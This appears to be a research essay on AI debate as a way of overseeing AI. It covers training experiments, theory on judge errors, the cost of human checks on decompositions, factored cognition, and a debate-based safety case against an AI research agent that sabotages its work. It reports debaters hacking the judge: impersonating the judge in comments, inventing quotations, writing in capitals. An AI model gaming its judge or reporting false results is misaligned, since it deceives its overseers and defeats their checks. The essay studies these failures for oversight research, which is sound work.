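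One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. As Alice, it wrote a solution, and as Bob, it criticised that solution. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged eight times whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The judge stayed fixed during training. It could solve about 67 per cent of the test problems by itself, slightly more than the debating model could at the start of training, but the debating model soon overtook it.

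| What supplied the reward | Highest accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading only the solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training on true answers produced a result 4.7 points higher than training on the judge alone. Debate gained 2.1 of those points, or about 45 per cent. This percentage is rough because it comes from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with true answers.

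The critic mattered more later in training. Without it, accuracy peaked and then fell while the rewards kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and about 90 per cent of solutions contained them by 30 per cent of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. On tasks without known answers, nobody could tell when to stop training, so preventing this decline makes the critic more useful than the 2.1-point difference alone would indicate.

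These debates do not decompose claims. The judge reads the whole solution and the whole critique, and no subclaim becomes the topic of another round. The judge also has to rule on the final answer. Because that answer can be right even if a step is wrong, a judge who notices a mistake may still have to solve the problem. In a recursive debate, the judge could rule on only the disputed step.

The closest test to decomposition was a separate one without Bob, in which Alice had to write her solution as short numbered steps. The researchers hoped that small steps would be easier to judge, but accuracy peaked at a lower level than without the numbering and then fell faster. They suspect that the formatting took effort away from the mathematics. Nobody could challenge individual steps in this test, so it is weak evidence about recursive debate, but it suggests that dividing an argument into small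 pieces does not by itself make a judge harder to fool.

Bob learned to fool the judge as well. He pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but he also complained about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its answer length, Bob invented quotations and wrote in capitals. Letting Alice reply to Bob offset much of the damage. Bob won almost every debate when his critiques could be any length, so the researchers had to cap them at 150 words or fewer. They think hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless the rules restrict the players.

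A prover rewarded only for winning would have a similar reason to write decompositions that impress the judge. The 150-word limit suggests that a simple rule can sometimes curb such behaviour, though it also kept Bob from fully explaining subtle mistakes. In another test, the researchers trained Bob using the true answers. He learned to recognise correct solutions fairly well, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of them.

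In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers explain that they keep only Alice's first answer after training, so Bob may lie as long as the debates improve that answer. Decompositions could likewise be discarded after training, but they would still need to be sound during it, because in a recursive debate they determine which claim the judge sees and therefore which answers earn a reward.

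Arcadia Alignment imitated the effect of training by sampling many solutions and critiques from existing models and selecting the ones that did best with a judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered their accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and the debaters did not split problems into subclaims. The study lists protocols that encourage them to do so as future work.

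Cost is one obstacle to testing deeper debates this way. Sampling 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each and 20 replies to each critique took about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question. Every further round multiplies the number of calls.

All these trials also used models as judges, which may understate what debate can do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people can use a debate to correct a mistaken judgement, while weaker models do not. If that holds for decompositions, a trial could go better with people as checkers than with a small model.

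### How a few wrong verdicts can spoil learning

Any judge will make mistakes. In a November 2026 paper, Lechner and colleagues analysed how much these mistakes matter when verdicts are the only feedback. In their model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. For each, they propose an answer, exchange arguments and receive the judge's verdict on the debate as a whole. They never see the true answer, and they don't know beforehand which arguments will convince the judge.

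Learning can fail in this model even if the judge follows its rule perfectly. Suppose a proposer must choose between two arguments without knowing which is sound. The sound one leads the judge to the right answer whatever the opponent says, but after the weak one the judge accepts the opponent's reply. A proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument will win if the opponent's reply happens to agree with that answer. It then has no reason to change and can keep winning with the wrong answer forever. With random starting choices, this happens a quarter of the time. An opponent that attacks whenever an attack can succeed prevents this failure.

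Theory therefore gives some support to Guan and Hou's general point, since rewards that favour honesty between expert debaters may not teach beginners to be honest. However, their prover failed in a different way, in that it did not change even though it mostly lost.

Wrong verdicts can multiply the number of mistakes even when the debaters cooperate to learn the right answers. If the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*.

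The proof by Lechner and colleagues uses one repeated question and 4*d* possible arguments. The judge says yes only if the correct answer is yes and the debaters present one particular argument. Each debate has room for two arguments, so the debaters can try all of them in 2*d* debates. If they alternate between answering yes and no during these debates, they make *d* mistakes and then know the answer.

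If the judge wrongly says no the first *k* times it hears the convincing argument, the debaters can't rule out an argument until they have tried it *k* + 1 times. They then need up to 2*d*(*k* + 1) debates and make up to *d*(*k* + 1) mistakes. For *d* = 5, which means 20 possible arguments, the numbers grow with *k* as follows.

| Wrong verdicts | Debates needed to try everything | Mistakes along the way |
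|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 110 | 55 |
| 50 | 510 | 255 |

A better guessing strategy would lower these figures somewhat, but they would still grow in proportion to *d* × *k* under any strategy. Lechner and colleagues also found that, for any problem in their model, a strategy that takes a majority vote among 4*k* copies of the learner makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average.

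With labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus an amount that grows more slowly. Wrong verdicts add more mistakes in the example above because most verdicts there reveal almost nothing, whereas every correct label reveals the answer to its question. A single argument carries all the information, and each wrong verdict on it forces the debaters to go through the other arguments again.

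Errors can also leave debaters with nothing to learn from. In another example, the right answer is the same for every question, and a random pair of arguments leads the judge to it three times out of four. The debaters could find the answer by following the majority of verdicts. But if a third of the verdicts are errors that always favor the wrong answer, the debaters see equal numbers of yes and no, and get half of their answers wrong.

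A fallible check on decompositions could produce wrong verdicts of this kind. If a rejection ends the debate and the checker wrongly rejects 1 per cent of valid decompositions, an honest debater will lose about 96 of 1,000 ten-round debates.

The damage from a checker's errors would depend on their pattern. If the errors were random, a debater could repeat an argument a few times and learn from the average verdict. A blind spot can have the same effect as the contrived-sounding pattern the proof requires, in which errors fall on exactly the arguments that matter. If a checker always rejects an unfamiliar kind of valid decomposition, the debater can't learn from the verdicts that it is valid, however often the debater proposes it. More training on those verdicts would only teach the debater to stop proposing such decompositions.

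The theory covers only debaters who get one verdict on each whole debate. A person who checks every decomposition also tells the debater which step went wrong, which could make learning faster. But each additional check could also introduce an error, and Lechner and colleagues' model does not predict which effect would be larger.

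## How far human-checked decomposition scales

Human checking could fail to scale because people don't have time to give enough verdicts, or because a hard question has no decomposition that they could sensibly accept. Hiring more checkers or checking only a sample eases the shortage of time but doesn't help when no acceptable decomposition exists.

### How many checks a debate needs

A debate follows a single path through the tree of subclaims, so the number of checks grows with the number of rounds rather than the size of the tree. Suppose each claim has 99 subclaims and the debate lasts three rounds. The full tree contains 9,901 decompositions and 970,299 leaves, but one debate needs only three checks and a verdict on one leaf. Two more rounds would make the tree almost 10,000 times larger but add only two checks.

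The protocol from Li and colleagues can take about 190 debates to catch a lie reliably, which would mean 570 checks, three per debate. But many of these debates pass through the same claims. If the debater always splits a given claim the same way and says 66 of the 99 subclaims are true, people have at most 257 different decompositions to check: one in the first round, 66 in the second and 190 in the third.

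Training needs far more human checks. Suppose it takes 100,000 debates of ten rounds each, with one decomposition per round, and each check takes two minutes, about as long as people needed to compare two summaries in OpenAI's book project. Checking every decomposition would take about 33,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work for one person. Checking one in 20 would take about a year. Hard arguments would probably take longer to check. OpenAI's physics judges had up to ten minutes for each debate, and at ten minutes per check, both totals would be five times higher.

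### How little a judge has to read in theory

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how many bits of the question and the debate transcript a judge has to read to reach the right verdict.

1. The first debater writes out every step of a computation that answers the question. Each step combines two earlier bits by a simple rule, such as "1 if both are 1".
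2. The second debater points to a step that breaks its rule.
3. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows.

For a computation of *m* steps, the judge reads log₂ *m* + 3 bits. That is 23 bits for a million steps, since 20 bits are enough to number the steps. No method can do much better, because the judge must read at least 20 bits if the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question.

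Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that around 20 queries are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. This is slightly optimistic, since their formula gives 43 queries for a computation of a trillion steps. But the number grows very slowly, and the result covers essentially every problem that debate can solve in theory.

These figures don't measure how many decompositions people would have to check. Reading one bit is much less work than understanding an argument, and the judge in this method never has to check whether a decomposition is valid, because everyone knows the structure of the computation in advance. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the second debater can always find the broken step. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited, and whether debates between real language models need so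 few queries.

Saving people's time can also mean much more work for the debaters. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier protocol could settle a recursive debate with a single human judgement, but its running time would grow with the size of the whole tree, which is usually too large.

### What spot checks cost honest debaters

If people check only a sample of decompositions, the penalty for cheating has to be large enough to make up for the cases they miss. Suppose they check 5 per cent of decompositions at random and recognise 80 per cent of the misleading ones they see, so that they catch 4 per cent of all misleading decompositions. Suppose also that a debater gains 1 point from a misleading decomposition that isn't caught and loses *P* points for one that is. The average gain from cheating is then 0.96 − 0.04*P*, which is positive unless the penalty is at least 24 points.

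Honest debaters receive the same penalty whenever a checker rejects a valid decomposition. The table assumes that checkers reject 5 per cent of the valid decompositions they see, that the first rejection ends the debate, and that the honest debater would otherwise have won 1 point.

| Share of decompositions checked | Penalty needed | Chance of a wrongful rejection in ten rounds | Honest debater's average loss |
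|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 124 | 0.5% | 0.62 |
| 5% | 24 | 2.5% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 5.25 | 10% | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 22% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 40% | 0.50 |

Checking less often hardly changes the average number of points honest debaters lose, because the penalty rises as checks become rarer. More accurate checkers would help honest debaters much more. With 5 per cent of decompositions checked, lowering the rate of wrongful rejections from 5 to 1 per cent would cut the average loss from 0.62 to 0.12 points.

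Rare, heavy penalties are also hard to learn from. A debater that used 50 misleading decompositions would have about a 13 per cent chance of never failing a check, in which case training would reward it for all 50.

### Finding a decomposition and verifying one

More checking can't help if a question has no decomposition that people can verify. The factored cognition hypothesis is that such decompositions exist. Rohin Shah set out two versions of it in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*.

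In the strong version, a person can answer a question either directly or by breaking it into subquestions and combining their answers correctly. In the weak version, every correct answer has a tree of decompositions that a person can verify, even if nobody could have found the tree unaided. To verify it, the person checks each leaf and sees, at every other node, that the answer is right if its subanswers are. The person must also never approve a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct.

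An old puzzle shows that a proof can be easier to follow than to find. If you remove two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard, 31 dominoes can't cover the remaining 62 squares. Few people find the proof, but most can follow it. Every domino covers one black and one white square, but the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

Debate needs only the weak version because the debaters find the tree, though they must be capable enough to do so. Amplification needs the strong version because a person decomposes the questions during training. Shah notes that a person could in principle find any tree by trying every possible decomposition, so the gap between the two versions depends on how much computation is allowed.

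Supervision brings the stronger demand back into debate if debaters may use only decompositions that people would have written themselves. But the weaker demand is still enough if checkers accept any decomposition they can verify. For example, a checker could approve the domino proof without having thought of looking at the colours.

Even the weak version is demanding, because it allows no false acceptances. Ought's judges fell far short of it, often overlooking missing evidence in arguments about film reviews.

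### Demski's attempt to do without the hypothesis

Demski looked for a case for debate that needs neither version, borrowing an idea from Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher. Armstrong suggested that if an outcome violates a person's values, there is always some way to explain to that person why it is bad. Demski similarly assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it, and that every misleading defeater has a defeater of its own.

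In Demski's game, a person judges each new statement on its merits. A player who defeats the previous statement gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. The loss is larger than the gain so that a beaten player will concede instead of trying another dishonest reply in the hope that the debate ends there. Nobody has to approve a decomposition, so the game would need no checkers.

Shah replied that Demski's assumption leads back to the weak version. One can support an answer by naming the best objection to it, then the best reply to that objection, and so on, which produces a tree of arguments. Demski answered with an example. Suppose Plato ate fish for lunch on a certain day but no evidence of it remains. "Fish" is then the correct answer to what he ate, but no argument supports it, so a tree of surviving arguments can't cover every correct answer. Shah eventually agreed that Demski's assumptions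 do not seem to imply the weak version.

Shah pointed out that if good arguments also have defeaters that would convince a person, no scoring rule can distinguish honest players from dishonest ones. Demski did not want to rule out such defeaters, because a sufficiently intelligent opponent might talk people out of anything. The remaining hope was that honest objections are easier to find during training than convincing lies, but Demski admitted that it would be hard to become confident of this.

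Demski claims only that the approach works for questions whose answers have a justification short enough for a person to check directly, such as a delivery route of a stated length. People need decompositions for questions with longer justifications, so even if the claim is right, the approach can't replace supervised decomposition for those questions.

In the same discussion, a member of OpenAI's debate team said that ordinary debate gives debaters no incentive to be honest about something they know if no argument for it that people can understand reaches its leaves within the allowed number of rounds. Cross-examination could remove this limit in theory, but the team member doubted that it would for real debaters, because of obfuscated arguments.

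### Understanding a problem piece by piece

A separate reason to doubt the strong version is that people rarely know the right subquestions when they start on a hard problem. They ask one, learn something from the answer, and think of a better one. The developers of the placebo-finding programs worked this way.

Factored cognition makes it difficult to find the right subquestions, because each person works on a small task for a short time and has few chances to revise their questions. They also receive the answers as text, without the understanding that comes from working them out. If finding the right subquestions is most of the work, dividing up the rest won't help much.

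Debate avoids most of this problem because the debaters can explore beforehand and present a finished decomposition. The checker still has to understand it and may need to learn new ideas to do so.

Small experiments with people can't settle whether the strong version of the hypothesis is true. Amplification is supposed to approximate trees of roughly 10³⁰ questions, the size of a tree 99 levels deep in which every question has two subquestions. A few dozen people with half an hour each might fail to solve a hard textbook exercise even if a tree that large would succeed. This is a reasonable reply to disappointing experiments, but it also means that no affordable experiment could be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

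Researchers can test whether people can supervise a debate by measuring how often checkers accept bad decompositions. This doesn't require building a large tree of subclaims, because a checker judges one decomposition at a time.

### Knowledge with no short explanation

Some expert concepts are hard to explain to a layperson in a few words. Barnes and colleagues expected the trouble they had with the iceberg's displacement to get much worse with less familiar ideas.

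More space and time would help when a concept takes a long time to explain, but some experts can't explain how they know something at all. Barnes and colleagues did not expect debate to work when a debater has evidence that something happens but doesn't know why, as with the slinky puzzle.

Suppose an experienced radiologist thinks that a shadow on a scan is probably a tumour. A debater could break this claim into subclaims about the shadow's edges, density and shape. But the radiologist may be responding to a combination of features that nobody has put into words, so a checker would be right to suspect that the subclaims leave something out.

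The debater could instead argue from the radiologist's record, using the subclaims that she was right about 95 of the last 100 similar shadows and that this shadow is similar to those. A layperson can check the first subclaim if good records exist, but checking the second may require the same expertise as checking the original claim. Arguments from a track record can therefore make some expert knowledge checkable, but they don't always remove the part that only an expert can judge.

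### What the 2025 safety case requires of people

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. A developer would have to show four things:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
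2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers almost all the time.
3. The agent remains that accurate once the company is using it.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

Human judgement matters most for the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to even out during training, but the developer has to show that systematic errors are limited, both in the people who judge debates and in the model that imitates them.

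The developer could test judges on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, and look for known biases elsewhere. But judges who do well in mathematics may do badly on other subjects, and people may have biases that nobody has identified. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

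Checking decompositions would also help with the problem that a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims. Cross-examination addresses this, but the sketch uses prover-estimator debate, which doesn't include cross-examination. A checker could look for such changes instead, but would also need to see earlier rounds if the meaning shifts gradually.

But these checks are human input too, so the developer would have to limit systematic error in verdicts on decompositions as well as on leaves, and in any model that takes over the checking. The checks would therefore strengthen the safety case only if the developer had measured errors such as overlooking missing evidence and found them small.

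Human checks on decomposition would do little to help debate establish truths that an agent knows only from seeing many examples. Buhl and colleagues accept that debate may be unable to answer questions about such truths, and they worry more about false claims that debaters can defend convincingly.

When UK AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, posted the sketch online, one commenter argued that even an ideal debate with good judges might fail to find the truth on the questions that matter, because some answers may depend on rules of thumb that are hard to justify. Another commenter feared that debates would lead judges to kinds of questions they had never considered, which they might answer in a confused way or only after a long time.

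Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, broadly agreed with the second concern. One response would be to design debates that report uncertainty when they move too far from the questions people usually answer correctly. Checkers could similarly reject decompositions they don't understand. The debaters would then know some answers that nobody could use. Irving thought this might be acceptable if people could still get enough useful answers to other questions, but not if they needed the missing answers to keep up with rival AI systems.
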